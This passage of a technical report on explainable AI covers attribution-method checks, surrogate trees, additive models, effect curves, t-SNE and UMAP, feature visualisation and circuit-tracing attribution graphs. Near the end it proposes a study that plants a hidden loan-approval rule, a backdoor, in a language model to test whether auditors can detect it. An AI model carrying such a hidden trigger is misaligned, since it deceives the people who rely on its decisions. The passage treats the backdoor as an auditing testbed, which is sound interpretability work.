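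The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the effect of showing explanations, which was the randomised factor. The correlation between seeing explanations and harmful switching was only 0.105. That amounts to about 0.3 more harmful switches per person over the twelve cars, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so there may have been no increase.

The stronger results concern perceived transparency, which the researchers measured after the task, so people who had already switched to the AI's answers may have rated it more highly to justify switching. The direct effect is also fragile. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches, and the relationship turned negative only after the analysis adjusted for ratings of competence and responsibility, which were closely correlated with transparency.

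The AI was no better than a coin toss, so people also had nothing to gain from routinely following it. It gave wrong advice far more often than a system a company would normally use. The result is a reason to include wrong advice when testing SHAP charts, but it doesn't prove that the charts increase harmful reliance.

### Checks before use

Before showing an explanation to anybody, developers can check whether it changes when the model changes. The usual check for a saliency map is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. For a network trained to find cancer in scans, the random version has learned nothing about cancer, so its map should look different. If both maps trace the outline of the shadow on a scan, the method may be responding to edges in the image. Developers can also train a second network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with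 those of the original.

Conversely, a picture can change when the prediction does not. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attribution maps but hardly changed the prediction. With methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, developers can repeat the calculation and check whether the same feature still has the longest bar.

A picture that passes these checks depends on the model, but it may not match the model closely enough to help anyone. In the controlled test of fidelity, people using heatmaps that were 70% correct did little better than guessing.

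The other check is whether methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order of features and 0 means no relationship. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each defines importance differently, as the two calculations for the high earner did. They recommend reporting the assumptions with the chart, such as the reference and the treatment of absent features.

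In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) draw heatmaps of TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME results side by side for one model, to show where the methods disagree. Each heatmap has a row for every feature and a column for every range of values. Red means that the range raises the score for the chosen class, and blue means that it lowers it. Squares on top show how often rules extracted from the model use that range. An expert might investigate why a range appears in many rules but has almost no effect according to LIME.

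Agreement between the rules and either TreeSHAP or KernelSHAP is more informative than agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, because those two both compute Shapley values. Three specialists who tried the interface found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explainable AI had trouble relating the rules to the attributions. The interface therefore seems better suited to people who check models than to a loan officer with a queue of applicants. If the methods disagree about which feature matters most, developers should not show the loan officer a ranking as though it were settled.

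Whether users can read the chart needs to be tested with people. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes common misreadings of SHAP charts, such as looking for a feature's value on an axis when the chart shows it by colour. In one example, a user concludes from a scatter plot that blood pressure raises the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients, but a chart that makes the number of patients easier to see shows the opposite.

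One tool asks users to write down what they think a chart shows, rewrites the statement so they can check it, and highlights the relevant marks or adds a better chart. In a trial with 25 people, 44% said they could interpret the statements from the original charts alone. When people had missed an error in a statement, they found it 56% of the time after seeing the improved chart. The trial had no comparison group that took a second look at the original chart, so some people might have found the error just by looking again.

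In the loan study too, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly (0.33) with their actual comprehension. A short test can use the questions from that study: what the model will recommend, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the other way. It should add a question about a conclusion the chart does not support, such as whether the applicant's score would rise by 0.25 if she earned more. Many designers do no testing. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, classified 542 papers on visualisations meant to increase trust in AI, and 196 reported no evaluation.

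## Simplifying a complex model

Developers can simplify a complex model to show how it behaves in general. They can train a small surrogate model to imitate it, use a small model in its place, or plot how its output changes with each feature.

### Surrogate trees and rule lists

To imitate the loan model as a whole, and not just around one case as LIME does, developers would follow these steps:

1. Gather past applications. They don't need to know who repaid.
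2. Run the loan model on the applications and record which ones it approves.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the recorded answers, with a limit on its depth.
4. Run both models on new applications and count how often they agree.

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the debt above $10,000?" Its depth is the largest number of questions needed to reach an answer. A rule list puts if-then rules in order, and the first rule that fits the applicant gives the answer.

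Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, define a surrogate's fidelity as the share of its predictions that match the complex model's. Its accuracy is the share that match the true outcome. Suppose a tree agrees with the loan model on 920 of 1,000 new applications. The loan model is wrong on 100 of them, and 60 of the 80 disagreements fall among those errors:

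| Applications | Number | Tree agrees with the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Model wrong | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

A loan officer who studies the tree to learn when to doubt the model would be misled about 60 of the model's 100 errors. In those cases the tree gives the opposite answer, which in a yes-or-no task is the right one, so the officer would expect the model to be right too. The tree is also right on 940 applications, compared with 900 for the model, so the bank would do better to use the tree. Developers should therefore report fidelity separately for the model's errors. They should also compare the tree's fidelity with that of a trivial surrogate. If the model rejects 92% of applicants, a surrogate that always answers "reject" also has 92% fidelity.

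There is no general threshold for when fidelity is high enough, as *DeforestVis* (2023) acknowledges. Its interface instead lets users compare surrogates of different sizes. A surrogate with high overall fidelity can still omit a very important rule. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) warns that a regulator who limits a tree's size to make it readable may lose the branches that reveal discrimination. If the loan model rejects 1% of applicants because of their sex, a tree that omits that rule loses only one percentage point of fidelity.

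A smaller decision tree can be the better choice. In early tests for *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), trees with up to 20 levels did worse on both measures of accuracy than trees with up to four, and gave much longer explanations. Laypeople interviewed for *EUCA* (2021) liked the logic of decision trees, but some did not want even a two-level tree on the first screen and suggested showing the main branches first and the rest on request. Some mainly wanted to find the branch for their own case, which a designer could highlight.

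People can also read a tree correctly without understanding the model behind it. In the user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), people could answer the questions about trees and rule-based models from their structure alone. Someone could answer all such questions correctly even if the tree described the original model poorly.

### How much detail a surrogate tree needs

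Zhang, Hall and colleagues tested trees of different depths on 57 psychology students at Cardiff University. The students had to tell which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol and colour intensity. The researchers told them that an AI did this almost perfectly and asked them to match it. One group had no tree, and the others had a tree of depth one, two or three. Everybody classified 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without feedback. The groups with trees then classified another 60 without the tree or feedback.

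Students with a tree were more accurate than those without, but accuracy was very similar across the three depths. Decisions took roughly three times as long with the deepest tree as with the shallowest. Even so, students with the deepest tree reported the most trust in the AI and the highest understanding. Trust was lower with the two smaller trees than with no tree.

In this task, adding levels to the tree made people slower and raised their ratings without visibly improving their predictions. Zhang, Hall and colleagues attribute the similar accuracy to a ceiling effect, meaning scores were already too high to show a difference, so a deeper tree might help in a harder task. They also suggest that students who had spent a long time on a deep tree may have rated the AI as trustworthy to justify the effort.

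Accuracy fell when the researchers took the trees away. They still conclude that the trees had helped students learn, but the evidence is weak because these students had classified 120 wines by then, whereas the group without a tree had classified only 60 before its test.

The AI's near-perfect accuracy also limits what the experiment can show about fidelity. A student who learned to classify the wines could therefore predict the AI, and had hardly any AI errors to notice. In the loan example, the AI's errors were exactly the cases where the tree failed.

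### Sparse and additive models

If a small model predicts well enough, developers can use it directly and need no surrogate. A sparse model uses only a few features or rules, for example a formula with three weights or a tree with four questions. Ordinary tree software chooses the best next question at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. Newer methods search for a small tree that is provably optimal.

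A generalised additive model can use more features but keeps their effects separate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the formula:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that the model learns for one feature. A loan officer can look up an applicant's income on one curve and debt on another, then add the two values to the constant β₀. In yes-or-no tasks, the sum is usually in log-odds, which the software converts into a probability. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) describes two modern versions. Explainable boosting machines learn the curves by gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections one after another, and neural additive models learn them with neural networks.

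These curves are the model itself, so their fidelity is perfect, but people can still misread them. If income and rent are closely correlated, the model may put most of their shared effect on the income curve. The rent curve may then be nearly flat even though rent is related to repayment. A sparse model with no weight for sex may still discriminate by sex through a correlated feature.

An additive model also cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose two medicines are harmless separately but dangerous together. A patient's risk of a bad reaction is 10% with neither medicine or just one, and 90% with both. If each of the four combinations is equally common, the best-fitting sum gives these risks:

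| Medicines taken | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | −10% |
| A only | 10% | 30% |
| B only | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 90% | 70% |

Using log-odds would avoid the impossible negative risk, but the sum would still be wrong. Developers can add a term for this pair of medicines. But twenty medicines make 190 pairs, and each added term is one more thing to read.

### Effect curves and what they hide

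Effect curves keep the complex model and summarise how its output depends on each feature. To plot partial dependence for medicine A, software changes every patient's record to "taking A", runs the model and averages the predictions. It then does the same with "not taking A". If the model has learned the true risks, the averages are 50% and 10%.

A adds 80 points of risk for patients who take B and nothing for those who don't, but a doctor who saw only these averages would conclude that it adds 40. Individual conditional expectation, or ICE, shows the difference by drawing a separate line for each patient, like the ceteris-paribus curves in the previous section. Half the lines stay at 10% and half rise from 10% to 90%. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. With thousands of patients the lines overlap, so developers may need to plot only a sample or colour the lines by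 another feature.

Both charts mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose well-paid applicants always request large loans and poorly paid applicants always request small ones, and the model scores both groups 0.80. To draw the partial dependence curve, the software also has the model score poorly paid applicants with large loans, who get 0.10, and well-paid applicants with small loans, who get 0.90. If the groups are the same size, the curve falls from 0.85 for small loans to 0.45 for large ones. Half the predictions averaged in the curve are for combinations of pay and loan size that never occur, so the model had no data on them.

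Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid most of these impossible cases:

1. Divide the range of loan sizes into narrow intervals.
2. In each interval, take only the applicants whose loans fall inside it.
3. Change each loan to the bottom and then the top of the interval, and average the difference in the model's score.
4. Add up these differences from left to right.

If the average change is −0.02 between $10,000 and $12,000 and −0.03 between $12,000 and $14,000, the curve falls by 0.05 from $10,000 to $14,000. But each interval contains different applicants. If the effect of loan size depends on income, the accumulated curve may not match any applicant, and an officer shouldn't use it to predict what would happen if one applicant doubled her loan.

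Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a model such curves convey. For each new case, they read the value off each curve, added the values and compared the total with the model's prediction. They also turned SHAP and LIME scores into curves by averaging the scores of cases with similar feature values. They measured the match with R², where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME.

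The ranking depends on correlation between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary. In the medicine example, it gives exactly the figures in the last column of the table. SHAP did worse than partial dependence by 0.005 on artificial data with independent features, but better by 0.096 on the real data. ALE was not detectably better than partial dependence, although it was designed for correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that interactions cancelled out its advantage, but did not test this.

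Their method also provides a quick warning sign of correlated features. Developers can multiply each partial dependence curve by a fitted weight and see whether the reconstruction improves on new cases. It should not improve if the features are independent. When the researchers set the correlation between features to 0.85, refitting improved the reconstruction by 59% for a neural network but only 4% for a random forest, a model that averages many trees. A small improvement therefore doesn't rule out strong correlation, and developers need a separate reference value for each kind of model.

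The reconstruction measures the information a program extracts from the curves, but a doctor looking at twenty curves may not be able to combine them.

### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a simple, visible model. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a linear model. The main versions of the model used two or eight features, with visible or hidden weights. Participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and the model's rounded predictions were the same in every version for all but one apartment. Differences in behaviour could therefore come only from how the researchers presented the model.

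In the visible two-feature version, people could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, they guessed the model's prediction (forward simulation), then saw it and estimated the price themselves.

People with the visible two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. Those with the visible eight-feature model guessed least accurately, even though they had the most information. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction.

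To see whether people would notice a serious mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected its overestimate less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Did visible weights reduce correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
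| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message about the unusual rooms | No significant difference |

The published test statistics imply that the harm was modest where it occurred, between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which stayed on screen in the first two experiments. When they could see the weights, their guess was closer to the model's prediction and so, like that prediction, too high.

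Anchoring of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, because the harm remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess. The effect of the warning is consistent with distraction, but pointing out the odd rooms would probably help whatever the reason people had overlooked them. The experiment also does not prove that the warning removed the harm completely, because the difference with the warning had a p-value of 0.10 for one of the two unusual apartments.

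The third experiment produced the main contrary finding. Asking people for their own estimate first may have made them examine the apartment before the weights could distract them. The experiment also changed other parts of the procedure, but this possible benefit is a reason to ask for a first estimate in practice as well as in research.

A more recent comparison favours transparency, but it relies mostly on ratings. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants found predictions easier to validate with transparent AI assistance than with a black box (8.8 against 7.8) and felt more confident (9.1 against 7.8). One participant worked 1.5 times faster with transparent assistance from the start, but about half as fast when using it for quality control. These figures don't show whether anyone caught more errors. The apartment experiments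 tested laypeople using one linear model, so we can't tell from either result how well a trained loan officer would spot an additive model's errors.

### Interpretable models or explanations of opaque ones

In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Cynthia Rudin and colleagues criticise researchers for repeatedly confusing two tasks: designing an interpretable model and explaining a black box. They argue that simple yet accurate models exist for many real problems. If so, a bank that uses a complex model and a surrogate accepts the risk of a wrong explanation for little or no benefit.

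The usual reply is that simplicity costs accuracy. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes practitioners who would rather keep an accurate black box and explain its predictions afterwards. The size of the cost depends on the data. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, the measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
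| Complex models, average of four | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Reconstruction from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Reconstruction from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Reconstruction from ALE | 0.870 |
| Reconstruction from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model lost only 1.7 points against the average of four complex models, though it would probably have lost more against the best one for each dataset. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), however, notes that additive neural models often lag behind XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones, but weaker where complex interactions dominate.

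The gap may also narrow as methods improve. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its neural network, which is designed to be interpretable, beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and performed almost as well as black boxes. These results need independent confirmation because the network's developers made the comparison themselves.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, so developers have to try several. The methods that searched most thoroughly for small models took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues measured interpretability with proxies such as tree size and did not test whether people understood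 the models.

All of this evidence concerns data in tables, where each column already has a meaning. A single pixel in a scan means nothing to a doctor, so a short formula or a set of curves over raw pixels would not help her. Anyone who wants an interpretable model for images must first find features that people can recognise.

Selbæk and Hammer also argue that, even when the complex model is more accurate, a person reading its partial dependence curves learns no more than she could from an additive model, provided the features are independent. In that case, the curves leave out exactly the interactions that an additive model would leave out. The bank gets better predictions by keeping the complex model, which still uses the interactions, but neither the loan officer nor an auditor can see them in the curves.

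Developers should train both kinds of model, compare their payoffs on held-out cases and keep the complex one only if the difference matters for the decision. They should also check whether people can use the simple model. One of Selbæk and Hammer's datasets has 57 features, so an additive model of it would have 57 curves. People in the apartment experiments struggled with only eight visible weights.

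The people who benefit from seeing inside a model may not be the ones making decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that the model gave bathrooms a large weight, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment, knowing the model would overprice it. An auditor with time to study a loan model could find its weak points the same way. For people making decisions, the researchers suggest warnings about unusual cases, which they tested, and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them, which they did not test.

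## Visualising the inside of a neural network

The charts in the last two sections relate a model's output to its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also draw what happens in between.

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 512 units turns every scan into 512 numbers, which we can treat as the scan's position in a space with 512 dimensions. A researcher can map many scans in this space, look for the inputs that strongly activate one unit, or trace the steps that led to a single output.

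### Maps of internal representations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the scans vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and plots each scan along those two. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

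Dropping the other 510 directions can shrink the distance between two scans but never increase it. A wide gap in a PCA plot is therefore real, provided the software hasn't rescaled the axes. Overlap is less informative because, if the two plotted directions cover 30% of the variance, groups that look mixed may be far apart in the directions the plot leaves out.

The methods t-SNE and UMAP try to keep neighbours together instead of preserving distances in general. For every pair of scans, t-SNE first computes the probability that scan i would pick scan j as its neighbour:

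p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the original distance, and the sum is over all scans k other than i. The software chooses a separate σ for each scan so that each has roughly the number of neighbours the user sets. It then moves points around a flat picture until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as well as possible.

Suppose nine scans form three groups of three, and the user asks for two neighbours per scan. The three scans in each group are equally far apart.

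| Pair of scans | Original distance | Neighbour probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both in group A | 1 | 50% |
| Both in group B | 10 | 50% |
| Both in group C | 1 | 50% |
| One in A, one in B | about 100 | about 0 |
| One in A, one in C | about 1,000 | about 0 |

Group B is ten times as wide as group A, but their probabilities are identical, so t-SNE would draw them the same size. Group C is ten times as far from A as B is, but the probabilities for both pairs are practically zero, so the gaps in the picture depend mainly on where the software first placed the points. A PCA plot would show the distances between the groups correctly, but shrink A and C to dots.

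UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. It also adjusts for how crowded each point's surroundings are, so the sizes of clusters and gaps are unreliable. One setting controls how tightly the points may pack, so a dense cluster may partly reflect the user's choice of setting.

Suppose a t-SNE plot of 1,000 scans shows a separate island of 40. The developer can check it against the original 512 numbers:

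1. Find each island scan's ten nearest neighbours in the original space. If nine of the ten are usually on the island, the group is real. About 4% would be there by chance.
2. Before claiming that the island is compact or remote, compare the original distances within it and between it and the other scans.
3. Redraw the plot with other starting positions and neighbour settings.
4. Shuffle each of the 512 numbers among the scans and draw the plot again. Any islands that still appear come from the method or the settings.

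If all 40 scans contain a metal clip, the network's activations carry information about clips. The clips may not affect the risk score, though, because later layers don't necessarily use that information. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. To test whether the clip matters, the developer has to edit it out of the scans and see whether the scores change.

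### Examples that activate a unit

To find out what a single unit responds to, researchers can search a collection of photographs for those that activate it most. They can also generate a synthetic image, called a feature visualisation, by starting from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the unit's activation. The simplest version of this method produces something close to noise, so developers add constraints such as small shifts and rotations, which also affect how the image looks.

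*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether natural images or feature visualisations help people predict a unit's response. Each unit was a feature map in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw images that activated the unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

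Ten people did the main experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If we assume people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of cases with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

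A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the result and found no significant difference between laypeople and people familiar with such networks. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. A designer who shows only one image of a unit therefore leaves out much of what helps people.

Part of the advantage of photographs may come from overall resemblance. If a unit responds to floppy ears, the nine photographs that activate it most may all show dogs, so people can pick the new photograph of a dog without knowing that the ears matter. The task was also as easy as possible, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range.

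In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with more than 1,900 crowdworkers, 767 units and nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable weights, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of one million. Neither more weights nor more training images made units easier to predict. With photographs, people scored about 80% on every network, and they scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

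Photographs helped people more than synthetic images on every network where the researchers tested both. One network had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Its synthetic images were clearly more helpful than those of the ordinary version, but photographs still helped much more. Scores also fell sharply when the new photographs differed less in how strongly they activated the unit. People had apparently learned to recognise the extremes, which does little to help them understand the moderate activations that make up most of a network's activity.

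Both experiments test whether people understand a single unit. Someone who can predict a unit's response may not know how it affects the network's answer, so 92% accuracy here does not show whether the pictures would help a doctor decide when to trust a risk score.

Researchers have since shifted away from single units, partly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The examples that activate such a unit most strongly may show only one of these. Researchers instead use sparse autoencoders and similar tools to extract features, only a few of which are active at once. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had done this for models with billions of weights by mid-2024. In language models, people interpret features by reading passages that activate them, though some features are still polysemantic.

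### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one output. When a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a graph might show "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which in turn activate features that promote the word "Austin". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such graphs as follows:

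1. Train a substitute for parts of the model. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of the components that process each word separately. It does so with features of which few are active at once. The largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Fit the substitute to one prompt. The researchers add its errors back as separate nodes. They also freeze attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, at the values it had on this prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly.
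3. Draw the graph. The nodes are input tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs. An arrow's weight is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.
5. Group features that play a similar part into "supernodes".
6. Label each feature or group from the text that activates it, the words it promotes and its connections.

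Pruning has to count indirect influence. Suppose "say Austin" provides 80% of the input to the output "Austin", and a Texas feature provides 10% directly. If the Texas feature also provides half the input to "say Austin", its total influence is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.50. In matrix form, with A holding each node's share of the input to every other node, the total over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

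where I is the identity matrix. The shares ignore whether an arrow raises or lowers activity, so a high total can belong to a feature that worked against the answer.

Researchers can test the finished graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph implies.

### What each step leaves out

Without the corrections for a single prompt, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts. The corrections guarantee that the outputs match, but they enter the graph as error nodes that nobody can interpret. When the model refused a request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the cause of the refusal.

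Graphs made with attention frozen do not show why information moved from one word to another. A model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since described a way to explain attention and add it to the graphs.

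The graph also contains only active features. If a model invents an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features, the graph doesn't show those features by default, even though their suppression is the most important fact.

An unpruned graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so pruning is unavoidable. The completeness score below measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from features still in the graph. The figures are for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

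| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes leaves out over 40% of this input. A published diagram with half a dozen boxes leaves out more, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

Grouping hides differences between features. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve. A box labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts. The researchers group features by hand according to what matters for the prompt, and they say this probably loses information.

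Labels can be wrong even when experts write them. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for subtler features that can't be plotted completely, such as the many that relate to refusing requests.

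Experiments on the original model reveal some of these errors. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly showed a separate path for the last digit, but not the exact effect of suppressing features. Across many pairs of features, the influence estimated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The estimates were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

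### Automatic labels and how researchers scored them

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. Three projects from 2026 tried to automate the work.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph. To score a group, they summarised it in words in a separate step, then had a language model try to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to the group. In a second test, the model had to identify which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

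In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's original units by which input words drive them and which outputs they promote. A language model wrote the labels, and a "simulator" model used each label to predict the strength of these effects. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested each feature on several related prompts before labelling it. On a prompt about Dallas, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is", but the other prompts showed that it became active just before the word "capital", whatever the preceding word was. To score groups of features, they suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for Texas and checked whether the model's answer changed to "Austin".

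| Test | Human version | Automatic version | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: find the group's member | 66.6% | 80.8% | 22.1% |
| Patel and colleagues: find the matching texts | 81.8% | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| Arora and colleagues: predict effects of input words | 0.78 | 0.77 | – |
| Arora and colleagues: predict effects on outputs | 0.65 | 0.81 | – |
| Birardi and Paulo: change the answer to "Austin" | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 | 0 of 49 |

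The automatic version looks at least as good as the human one in every comparison. However, Patel and colleagues' first test favours their own method, because GPT-5 mini had formed the groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test used. A language model also wrote the summaries of the human groups, so the experiment compares ways of grouping and doesn't measure the quality of human labels. On arithmetic, where researchers already know much of the structure, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture it.

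Arora and colleagues compared labels, but only on eight groups and with a single expert. The language model wrote 20 candidates for each label, and the comparison used the one that scored best. A label that helps a simulator model also may not help a person. In an experiment on the model itself, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, which gave some independent support for the labels.

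The swap test is the most convincing because it depends on the model's behaviour rather than another model's reading of a description. Groups containing the wrong features should not have been able to redirect the answer, and amplifying the most influential features regardless of their labels worked in at most 6 of 49 cases. However, the difference between 40 and 38 is too small to matter, and the human groups covered only the Texas side of each swap. The method also worked less well elsewhere, succeeding in 73% of all swaps between states and only 19% of swaps between painters. Even a perfect score would show only that the groups control the answer, not that a person could predict it from the labels.

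### Useful to experts, or better for their judgments?

There is good evidence that specialists find attribution graphs useful. Ameisen and colleagues used them to form hypotheses, then tested these by changing features in the original model, and many were supported. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models. Neuronpedia, a website with an interactive viewer for the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

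Automatic labels may also help specialists decide where to look. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs, had a language model select ten, and judged two of those ten interesting. In one of the two, features about rivers were active before the model completed the name of a river that the prompt had not mentioned.

None of this work compared people who had a graph with people who didn't. A researcher who found a mechanism in a graph might have found it as quickly by trying different prompts. Successful cases are also more likely to be published, although Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless. A tidy graph could even make judgments worse by giving its reader too much confidence. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of these methods.

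The image experiments measure people's judgments against a comparison group, but only for judgments about single units. In the value-of-information study by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a language model read the descriptions of internal features in place of a human auditor.

Researchers could test attribution graphs directly by planting a flaw in a model. They could train one language model to approve any loan application that mentions a particular town, and another to judge applications without this rule. All participants could question both models for an hour, and a randomly chosen half would also get attribution graphs. They would then say whether each model had a hidden rule, name it, and predict the models' decisions on new applications. Researchers would use the model without the rule to measure how often participants reported a hidden rule that did not exist. A further group would get graphs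 with shuffled labels as a placebo.

Recruiting enough specialists would be the main difficulty. If 60% of people found the rule by questioning the model and 80% found it with graphs, the formula for comparing two groups shows that a study would need 79 people per group to detect the difference. A dozen experts could say what they thought of the tool, but a study that small would probably miss even an improvement of this size.

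## Presenting confidence, written reasons and the advice itself

Most people who act on a model's advice see its answer, often with a confidence figure and a paragraph of reasons, but never look inside the model. Designers choose what to show with the answer, and whether people see the answer before or after thinking about the case themselves. These choices can change what people decide, even when the advice is the same.

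### What a confidence figure means

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two models each read 200 scans and always state a confidence of either 90% or 60%:

| Stated confidence | Scans | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 55 |

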